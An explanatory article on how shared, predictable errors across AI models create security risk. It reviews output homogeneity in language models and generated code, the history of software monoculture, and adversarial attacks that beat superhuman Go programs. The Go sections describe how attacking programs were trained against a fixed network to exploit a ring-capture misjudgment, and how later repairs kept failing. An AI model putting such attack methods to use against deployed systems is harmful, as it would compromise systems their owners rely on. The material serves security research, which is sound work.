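# Predictable mistakes shared across AI models as a security risk

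## How a model's mistakes come to be repeated and known in advance

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. A company trains a model once and then serves copies of it to many people, who use it to answer questions, write software and run agents (models that act through tools, such as by running commands or installing software). The copies share the same learned numbers, so they also share recurring errors, which are mistakes that a model makes repeatedly across separate runs, prompts or users. These errors matter for security because an attacker can rent the same model, learn what it tends to get wrong, and look for that mistake in systems with unrelated owners.

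Security engineers have long used the word "monoculture", borrowed from farming, to describe many systems that depend on the same component and so share its faults. Whether language models create a monoculture that attackers can exploit depends first on how often copies of a model make the same mistakes.

### Sampling, and why strangers get the same answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how varied these choices are. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Above zero, as *LLMbench* (2026) explains, the output comes from a random draw. To apply a temperature T above zero, the software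 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the more likely token rises to about 0.99. At temperature 2, which is higher than most people would set, that token still has a probability of 0.75.

A model's answer is drawn at random, but every user draws from the same distribution, so how often copies of the model repeat each other depends on how uneven that distribution is. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 for some prompt, two users who enter that prompt will get the same answer at least 90% of the time (0.95 squared is 0.9025). If it spread its probability evenly over a thousand answers, they would match 0.1% of the time.

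Models' answers to open-ended requests are often heavily concentrated on one choice. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. *Oak* made up 95% of the trees named, whereas 31% of American students in an older survey gave *oak* first. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer took at least 80% of the total. When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the replies were *serendipity*. Word frequency doesn't fully explain this concentration. A sampler that chose among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would give the top answer an average share of 12%, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed.

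Training accounts for more of it. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. Parikh tested open models with a published checkpoint from each stage and found that fine-tuning on examples made the largest difference. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, this step raised the share of answers that matched the panel's favorite from 23% to 54%, and the share barely changed afterward. Part of the increase comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all. But the base models already ranked the panel's favorite above its main rivals in more than half the categories, so fine-tuning seems mostly to strengthen an existing preference. The way developers train a base model also matters. Of two DeepSeek models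 built on the same base, one gave eight identical answers in 35 categories and the other did so in seven.

These habits also persist over time. Parikh repeated 31 of the questions on 41 models after about three months, and the most common answer changed for two of the questions. Overall, the answers differed no more than two samples taken at the same time would. Someone who learned the models' usual answers in July could still have predicted most of them in September.

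### Generative monoculture in code

Naming trees is an extreme case, since the answer is one word long. A program runs to many tokens, and there are usually many ways to write it. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked whether the narrowing shows up there as well. They defined generative monoculture as a gap in spread between what a model writes and the human material it learned from. Pick an attribute *h*, such as the algorithm a program uses, and a measure of dispersion, such as entropy (a measure, in bits, of how uncertain an outcome is). Generative monoculture is then the condition

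$$\text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{gen}) < \text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{src})$$

where $P_{gen}$ is the distribution of the model's output and $P_{src}$ that of the human source. Note that this is a claim about a single model's range. It says nothing yet about how many systems depend on that model.

The coding test used 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with 20 correct human solutions to each. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each generated solutions until at least 20 per problem were correct. A plagiarism detector was then run on both collections. The human solutions scored zero on every problem, while the models' solutions scored extremely high and used a narrower range of algorithms.

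Narrowing toward good solutions is roughly what developers train for, and the models' code was more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission. It also ran faster and used less memory. Wu and colleagues warned that similar code across many companies could carry repeated vulnerabilities, but this was a conjecture, because they compared correct solutions with one another and did not look for security flaws. They also could not inspect the models' actual training data, so they used a public archive of contest solutions instead.

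The researchers also tried the obvious remedies. For code, neither a higher temperature nor a higher top-p (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p) closed the gap, and telling the model to act as a contest grandmaster lowered its accuracy. They tried stronger changes in a parallel test on book reviews, where the model's reviews were too positive. The chat version of Llama 2 gave almost uniformly positive reviews to 82% of books, compared with 2.8% for human reviewers. Asking for a review in the voice of a named person lowered the model's figure to 58%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 with no top-p limit left only about half of its reviews readable.

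A likely reason is that temperature acts on every token alike. Raising it makes an unusual algorithm more probable, but also makes a garbled variable name more probable, and the text becomes incoherent before the alternatives become common.

### Does later work agree?

AI models solve programming problems in fewer different ways than people do. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 24 models 50 times on each of 1,000 contest problems and estimated the effective number of different algorithms in each set of solutions. The best model reached 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human programmers. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about one to the score, and raising it further to 1.2 added another half. The estimate relies on a trained similarity measure that agrees only moderately well with stronger judges, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold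 gap.

The 2024 verdict on prompting now looks too pessimistic. When Jangra and Muresan showed a model its earlier solutions and asked for a different one, the best model they tried reached about 70% of human diversity. But this method requires someone to ask for a different solution, and ordinary variation in how people phrase a request seems to increase diversity much less. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written under the same prompting strategy were only 0.02 to 0.03 more alike in structure than programs written under different ones. Asking for something unusual can also produce another predictable answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the replies were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*.

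The evidence outside code is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to one prompt averaged 0.821, and answers to paraphrases of it averaged 0.781, which suggests that rewording hardly matters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the scale exaggerates similarity. Two answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express entirely different ideas, so much of the apparent sameness comes from sharing a topic. They also found that deliberate rewording raised measured diversity and made the most common idea less common, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. They did not dispute that answers are concentrated, and in their own sample 80.5% of metaphors about time compared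 it to a river.

I think Schaeffer's group has the stronger argument about measurement, and exact-match counts like Parikh's avoid the problem altogether.

Changing the temperature also has little effect in this later work. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports an appreciable effect in only one version of a group of story-writing models, the one that was fine-tuned on examples and not trained further. Users often cannot change the temperature at all. When Parikh requested temperature zero, 47 of the 105 models, as served online, gave answers just as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward.

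### When a repeated mistake becomes a weakness

Repetition alone gives an attacker nothing. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The error recurs. A slip that a model makes once in a million runs is useless to somebody planning ahead.
2. An outsider can observe it, either in the output of the same model or in what its users publish.
3. Many deployments share it.
4. It has a security consequence.

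*Oak* meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. An invented package name or a repeated password can meet the fourth, because a stranger may be able to register the name or guess the password. For ordinary code, Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* that models favor a few standard templates for common features such as a login, so that one insecure design can reappear in unrelated programs. The diversity studies above bear almost entirely on the first condition, so the other three need separate evidence in each case.

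Shared mistakes can lead to two different harms. In a simultaneous failure, one event breaks many systems at once, including any backup built on the same component. In the other kind of harm, an attacker works out a flaw once and exploits it repeatedly, perhaps over months, with no two victims failing on the same day.

A worked example shows how the two come apart. Take 1,000 deployments, each with a 5% chance of containing a flaw. The expected number of flawed ones is 50, whatever the connection between them, because expected values simply add up. Correlation changes the spread around that figure. Let *N* be the number of deployments, *p* the chance of a flaw in each, and *r* the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that one deployment's flaw tells you nothing about another's and 1 means that all are flawed or none are. Each deployment contributes *p*(1−*p*) to the variance,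 and each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs contributes *r* times as much, which gives

$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

At *r* = 0 the standard deviation is about 7, so nearly every group of 1,000 contains between 30 and 70 flawed deployments. At *r* = 0.5 it is about 154, three times the mean. Since the count cannot drop below zero, this means most groups contain few flawed deployments and an occasional group contains hundreds. Even a small correlation of *r* = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 23.

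The risk of simultaneous failure therefore depends on *r*. The formula doesn't include whether the flawed deployments contain the *same* flaw, which determines how much work an attacker saves. An attacker can reuse the work done on one flaw against every copy of it, even at *r* = 0. If a model writes one particular flaw into each of 1,000 programs independently, with a probability of one in twenty, the number of flawed programs will stay close to 50, but the same attack will work on all of them. Correlation appears when the programs share an uncertain flaw rate, as when a new version of the model might write the flaw into half of all programs or into none.

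### How much code, from how few models

The third condition depends partly on market share. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, respondents said that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright and that they had written about 27% themselves without AI help. These figures are self-reported and grouped into coarse brackets. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

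The measured share is lower in widely used open-source software. AI World (2026) looked at a million critical repositories and found agents credited as co-authors on 10% of contributions in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. That method misses agent-written code that developers submit without crediting the agent. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Use is also concentrated, though the degree depends on the measure. Amplifying (2026), which keeps an index of the public output of 22 coding agents, attributed 91% of it to the top three in August 2026, and 77% to Anthropic's Claude Code alone. The index favors agents that sign their work, as Claude Code does, so its market share is probably below 77%. In the JetBrains survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work. Even at 39%, a large part of the profession uses one company's agent, though they don't all run the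 same version of the underlying model.

Most of the published experiments on recurring errors tested models that developers have since replaced, so a specific flaw or error rate from those experiments may no longer hold. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, while Kordonsky and colleagues, writing in early 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The underlying tendency has persisted in newer releases. In Parikh's panel, which includes models up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answers grew more conventional over successive releases in four of the six major model lines, though answers from some recent Claude models grew less conventional.

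## Software monoculture: worms, outages and the 2003 warning

Before language models existed, the argument about software monoculture was mostly about Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that a single flaw could reach most of the world's computers at once, because nearly all personal computers ran one company's operating system. One market researcher put Windows at 94% of sales to American consumers in 2002.

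### The case against a dominant operating system

Geer and his six co-authors identified two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. One hits a target that is unique and indispensable, such as an air traffic control system. Governments know where these targets are and can guard them with trained people. The other, which they called cascade failure, spreads by itself from one machine to the next. Nobody can post guards everywhere such an attack might go, and it spreads best among ordinary users, who own powerful computers and know little about security. Variety among machines would slow it down, because an attack that works on one might fail on the next. When nearly all machines have the same flaws, spreading the attack takes little guesswork about which flaws to exploit.

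Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, meaning spare copies. If a machine breaks down at random on one day in a thousand, two independent machines will both be down on about one day in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because a spare with the same flaw falls to the same attack as the original. The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" concluded that only diversification helps, and compared it to a farmer planting more than one crop.

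"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" also argued that Microsoft's dominant position made the flaws more numerous. The company tied its programs closely to Windows, which made the software more complex and made it hard for customers to leave. By the paper's rule of thumb, complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, so Windows, with four to six times as much code as its competitors, should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is the weakest step in the argument because it rests on code size, not a count of flaws. The paper's observation about repairs was better grounded. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch (a correction to installed software) about every six days. Many home users didn't know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing, so known flaws accumulated.

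*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* mainly proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. It opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, arguing that this would create two monopolies. Instead, it called for Microsoft to publish the specifications that other firms needed to build compatible products, and to offer programs such as Microsoft Office on rival systems.

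The dispute that followed was partly about who had published the warning. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @stake. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the authors had weakened their claim to independence by working with the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had backed the antitrust case against Microsoft. *CCIA Microsoft report*, an article that circulated on a mailing list, noted that the association's members included Microsoft competitors such as Sun, Oracle and AOL. In its introduction to the report, the association had already stated that the authors reached their conclusions on their own. Three years later Geer told eWeek, in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), that the risk had not changed, and claimed "total vindication" from the direction Microsoft was taking.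 The publisher's interests are a reason to check the argument against actual events, four of which are well documented.

### Four events

The Morris worm came first, on 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) is an account of the episode by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress. The infected machines all used system software from the version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. The first reports came in at nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm was on thousands of computers. The best-known estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, but this is based on the assumption that every site had the same infection rate as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed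 users put the figure between 1,000 and 3,000.

About three-quarters of the computers on the network ran some version of Unix, so even by the higher estimate, most Unix machines were not infected. The worm infected only VAX and Sun-3 computers. University programmers had patches ready within about a day, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the outbreak began. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes would have made it do so.

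Slammer was much faster. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database or its desktop version. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The same group reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000, the group's minimum estimate of the total, in under two and a half minutes. Geer and colleagues had written that Slammer and an earlier worm attacked "millions" of computers, far more than Slammer is known to have infected.

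Network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached nearly every machine it could. Many owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. The worm slowed down mainly because its own traffic clogged the networks. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy data, but the congestion disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call center.

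Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites used to protect their connections. It let outsiders read parts of a server's private memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Developers announced it on 7 April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because many sites had installed the patch before anyone could scan them. Every vulnerable site already had the flaw, so only knowledge of it had to spread before attacks could begin. The researchers recorded attempts to exploit it less than a day after the announcement, and eventually saw attempts from almost 700 sources.

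All but five of the top 100 sites had installed the patch within a day, and across the top million, the vulnerable share of encrypted sites fell to 11% after two days and 3% after nearly two months. Servers that used other encryption software, including Microsoft's, did not have the flaw. Patched sites could still be at risk, because a site proves its identity with a certificate tied to a secret key, and anyone who had already copied the key could still misuse it. Dumitraș (2014) found that three weeks after the announcement, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked.

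A faulty software update, not an attacker, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program companies install to detect intrusions. At 04:09 UTC, the company sent out a routine Falcon update that crashed the Windows machines that received it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It had withdrawn the file by 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. In that time 8.5 million computers went down, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*.

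Machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file too late for the rest, and recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* quotes Microsoft's explanation that so few machines caused so much disruption because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

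These events support the 2003 argument about shared components more than its focus on a dominant operating system. The Morris worm attacked utility programs and weak passwords, Slammer attacked a database, Heartbleed was a flaw in the OpenSSL library, and the CrowdStrike fault was in a security product. OpenSSL spread widely because it was free and useful, with no monopolist behind it. The 50% cap would have done little to protect the 75,000 databases that Slammer infected. It could have helped in 2024, since a hospital or airline with half its computers on Linux would have kept that half running.

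### Objections

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who wrote the 2003 warning with six others, still called monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he listed three flaws in the usual case against it.

The first was that computers with the same software are less alike than they look. They have different settings, firewalls, antivirus programs and patches, and some systems arrange their memory differently on each machine. Schneier cited the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Most Unix machines also escaped infection in 1988. But the 2024 outage shows that a failure can do great harm even if it affects only a small share of machines, when that share includes critical ones.

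His second objection was cost. A company that runs two operating systems needs two sets of skills and loses the savings of a single standard setup. He thought one system run by experts was far more secure than two run by people who knew each less well.

Repairs are also simpler when every machine runs the same system. After the Morris worm, one Unix vendor told GAO that it sold computers with three or four architectures, each with several versions of the operating system, so it had to write about 12 patches for each fix and check them all for new faults. But a patch only helps once people install it, as Slammer showed, and automatic installation can spread faults quickly. CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file through the same channel it used to deliver new defenses to millions of machines at once.

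Schneier's third objection was that a company gets very little diversity from two or three products, and may even become less safe, because an attacker can pick the weakest one. Whether this is right depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose a company runs two systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 19%, and the chance that both do is 1%. With a single system, the chance is 10%. Running two systems therefore nearly doubles the risk if an attacker can reach the company's customer records through either one, but cuts the risk to a tenth for a control room that can keep working as long as one system is up.

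Geer and colleagues worried about the control room's problem across a whole economy. Their cap applied to industries and governments, so one bank could have kept a single operating system, with its lower costs and simpler repairs, as long as enough other banks chose differently. This answers much of the objection about cost, though it helps less when banks depend on one another to stay open. Diversity also does little to protect software by leaving each program with fewer users. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so software with few users had become a practical target too.

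### How many flaws do different systems share?

Schneier's claim that two systems are "little better than one" can be checked against records of real flaws. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) collected the flaws reported in the US National Vulnerability Database between 1994 and September 2010 for 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, BSD and Solaris groups. They removed vague or disputed entries, sorted the remaining 1,887 by hand, and counted how many affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

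Closely related operating systems shared many flaws. Of the 343 in Windows 2003, 253 were also in Windows 2000. Unrelated systems shared very few, and Windows 2003 had none in common with Debian, a version of Linux. More than half of the pairs of systems shared at most one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely and that lay outside optional applications.

They also tested whether records of past flaws could guide the choice of operating systems for a service that runs on four machines at once and keeps working correctly if an attacker takes over one of them. Using data up to 2005, they picked the four systems with the fewest shared flaws: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, only one flaw affected more than one of the four. It affected two, which would have been enough to defeat the service. If all four machines had run Debian, the best single choice on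 the earlier record, nine flaws would have affected all four.

The same data also show a drawback of diversity. Over the whole period, Debian alone had 25 remotely usable flaws outside applications, while the four diverse systems together had more than 280. Running all four therefore gives an attacker who needs only one way in over ten times as many flaws to choose from, though almost none of those flaws could be used to take down several of the machines.

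Some shared flaws are unavoidable. One flaw from 2008 affected nine of the 11 systems because it lay in the design of TCP, a protocol that computers must follow to exchange data over the internet. Schneier had already argued more generally that computers that are too different from each other can't communicate.

Garcia and colleagues acknowledged limits in their data. The database lists reported flaws, not break-ins. When an entry names one system, it is often unclear whether anyone checked the others, and less popular systems attract less scrutiny. Both problems could make diversity look more protective than it is. But the researchers also combined all releases of each system, which probably exaggerates the overlap between any two specific releases. The systems are old, and the study covered only software written by people. Independently written programs can still fail together, so low overlap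 between operating systems does not guarantee low overlap between AI models.

### From patching software to correcting a model

Much of this history applies to AI models. The events of 2003 and 2024 suggest that a model's shared errors can do serious harm even if the model doesn't dominate the market. Geer wrote in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* that "errors are statistical while exploitation is not". Programmers make mistakes by chance, but an attacker who finds one can exploit it wherever it exists.

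A conventional flaw is in every copy of the affected version, but a model may write a flaw into only some of its programs, so an attacker has to find out which ones. This may not be much of an obstacle. The Slammer worm tried internet addresses at random and found nearly all vulnerable machines in ten minutes, even though fewer than one in 50,000 of the roughly four billion possible addresses led to one. A low chance of success protects victims more when each attempt costs money or attracts attention.

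Defenders lose more from this uncertainty. An administrator can check a server's version number to learn whether it has a conventional flaw, and researchers can scan the internet and warn the owners of vulnerable servers. When Durumeric and colleagues did this for Heartbleed, the owners they contacted were 47% more likely to install the patch. Programs written by a model have different text and no common version number, and an owner may not know which model wrote a program, or that a model wrote it at all.

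Models also differ from conventional software in how they are repaired. A programmer fixes a conventional flaw by changing the faulty lines, and any machine that installs the change is rid of it. Because a model has no such lines, its developer can instead train it further or give it new instructions, which usually makes an error less likely without ruling it out and can change the model's behavior elsewhere. Unlike the maintainers of OpenSSL, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, though this can spread a new error as quickly as it removes an old one. People who have downloaded a model keep the old version until they choose to change it.

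Replacing a flawed model helps most when the model itself makes the decisions, as an agent does when it chooses which command to run, because the corrected model will make the next one. Replacing it does not fix flawed code that the earlier version has already written, which stays flawed until somebody finds and rewrites it. Heartbleed's certificates are the nearest precedent, because that repair also left earlier damage in place. The certificates' owners had public instructions for replacing them, but most had not acted after three weeks.

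In 2014, Geer proposed that people rely only on products that can be updated after installation. He contrasted these with the home internet router, often years out of date when sold and impossible to update. A program that a model writes for a small business is in much the same position if no programmer maintains it.

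## The same misjudgment in several superhuman Go programs

Researchers found a recurring error shared by several programs that play the board game Go better than any human. They trained an otherwise weak program to exploit it, and a human player then learned the method from that program's games and used it without a computer's help. The only damage was lost games, so everyone involved could discuss the error and the attempted repairs in public.

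### Go and self-play

Two players, black and white, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Players score for their stones and for the empty areas that only their stones surround, so capturing one large group can decide a game.

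KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a given position and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A search procedure then tries promising moves and replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

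KataGo learns by playing games against itself. Training adjusts its network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its predicted outcomes match the actual results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a version trained on about 57 million games. Without search, that version played like a weak professional. They estimated that it was better than any human when its search used more than 128 visits per move.

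### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program in much the same way, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network on any position but did not need to see its weights. The attacking program began with random moves, so the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo and then with stronger ones.

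The researchers' first attacker exploited the rule for ending the game. KataGo without search would pass while behind on points, the attacker would then pass too, ending the game, and the attacker won 99.9% of games. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against this protected version, the new attacker used a completely different method.

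The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays far above human strength. The attacker's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

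The attacker is bad at Go in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's ranking in over 2,300 games on a public server. Most amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attacker therefore wins by exploiting a specific error in KataGo's play.

### What KataGo misjudged

The error concerns groups of stones that form a ring. In a typical game, KataGo surrounds a few of the attacker's stones with a closed loop of its own stones. The attacker gradually surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo could have saved the group with simple moves that, according to Wang and colleagues, even a player with a few months' experience might find. But it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

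David Wu suggested that the error arises because the network seems to estimate a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, that information can travel all the way around, and the network cannot detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

This remains a hypothesis, but experiments suggest that the ring itself causes the error. In several positions, Wang and colleagues opened the ring by altering one or two stones, without changing the best moves or the likely winner. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. Inside the network, the difference between the open and closed rings was clearest in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack altered the same channels.

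### Other programs, and a human player

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so a few wins by such a weak player are significant. But the drop from 97% against KataGo to about 6% or less shows that the attacker was closely fitted to KataGo. Even among versions of KataGo, attackers did best against the version they had trained on.

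A human player applied the method to other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer assistance. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose against anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people later used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so outsiders could not have studied its network directly.

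An attacker who understands the error can therefore adapt to a new target better than a program that has learned one way to exploit it. Finding the error took about a million games and the equivalent of six years of computing on one V100, a data-center processor, but anyone who reads about the result can skip that work.

The websites hit by Heartbleed all ran the same library. These Go programs have separately trained networks, but the open-source ones share a training method, self-play combined with search, which became standard after the success of DeepMind's AlphaZero. That makes them a looser kind of monoculture. A later section discusses whether separately trained language models also share errors.

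### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against the newest network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

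Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two further defenses. One was nine rounds of training in which a KataGo network learned to beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker learned to beat the improved network. The table shows how each network did against an attacker trained to beat it.

| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
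|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any training on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023, same defense | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024, same defense with new positions | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

Each repair worked well against the attacks it was designed for. After the developers added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network, those attackers won at most 3% of games against the May 2024 network in the same tests. A new attacker that built larger rings then won 75%, although its training used only 9% as much computing as KataGo's. The rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the defense made KataGo worse, because the attackers were trained differently.

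Alternating training gave partial protection. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers without access to the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much computing as defense. A defender can block a known attack with relatively little computing, but the next variant has so far always worked.

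The other defense was a different network design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points, and Wu had suspected that this caused the trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The new system reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. An attacker adapted to it still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

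Tseng and colleagues also built a small position in which black was winning, but the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid the error. They consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation.

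Nearly all the reliable attacks used rings. The exception was the "gift attack". *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, explains that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture at once because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked much less well with more search.

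A person who can defend against one kind of ring can almost certainly defend against the others, because they all pose the same problem to a human player. The networks did not generalize like this, even after training on many examples. Pelrine again reproduced several of the attacks by hand. He beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and, on his third attempt with the larger rings, the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another version of the ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

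The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers were starting to release larger ones, so the win rates may not hold for the current program. Outside Go, too, a repaired network has proved vulnerable to a new attack. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Further training cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker, trained from scratch, found a different weakness.

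### Why strong play hid the error

In theory, idealized self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training fell short because it learned mainly from games between copies of itself. Rings are rare in such games. When one appears, both copies tend to misjudge it in the same way, so neither is likely to attack it and show that it was vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that a program whose only opponent reasons exactly as it does may stop exploring alternatives.

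Ordinary use did not expose the error either. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the error. Playing strength reflects a program's results against its usual opponents, and none of them were building rings on purpose. Researchers still use KataGo to judge positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's evaluations to measure tension on the board and reports that the measure stays stable as the amount of search changes. That check used KataGo's self-play games, so it is reasonable for ordinary positions but unlikely to reveal an error of this kind.

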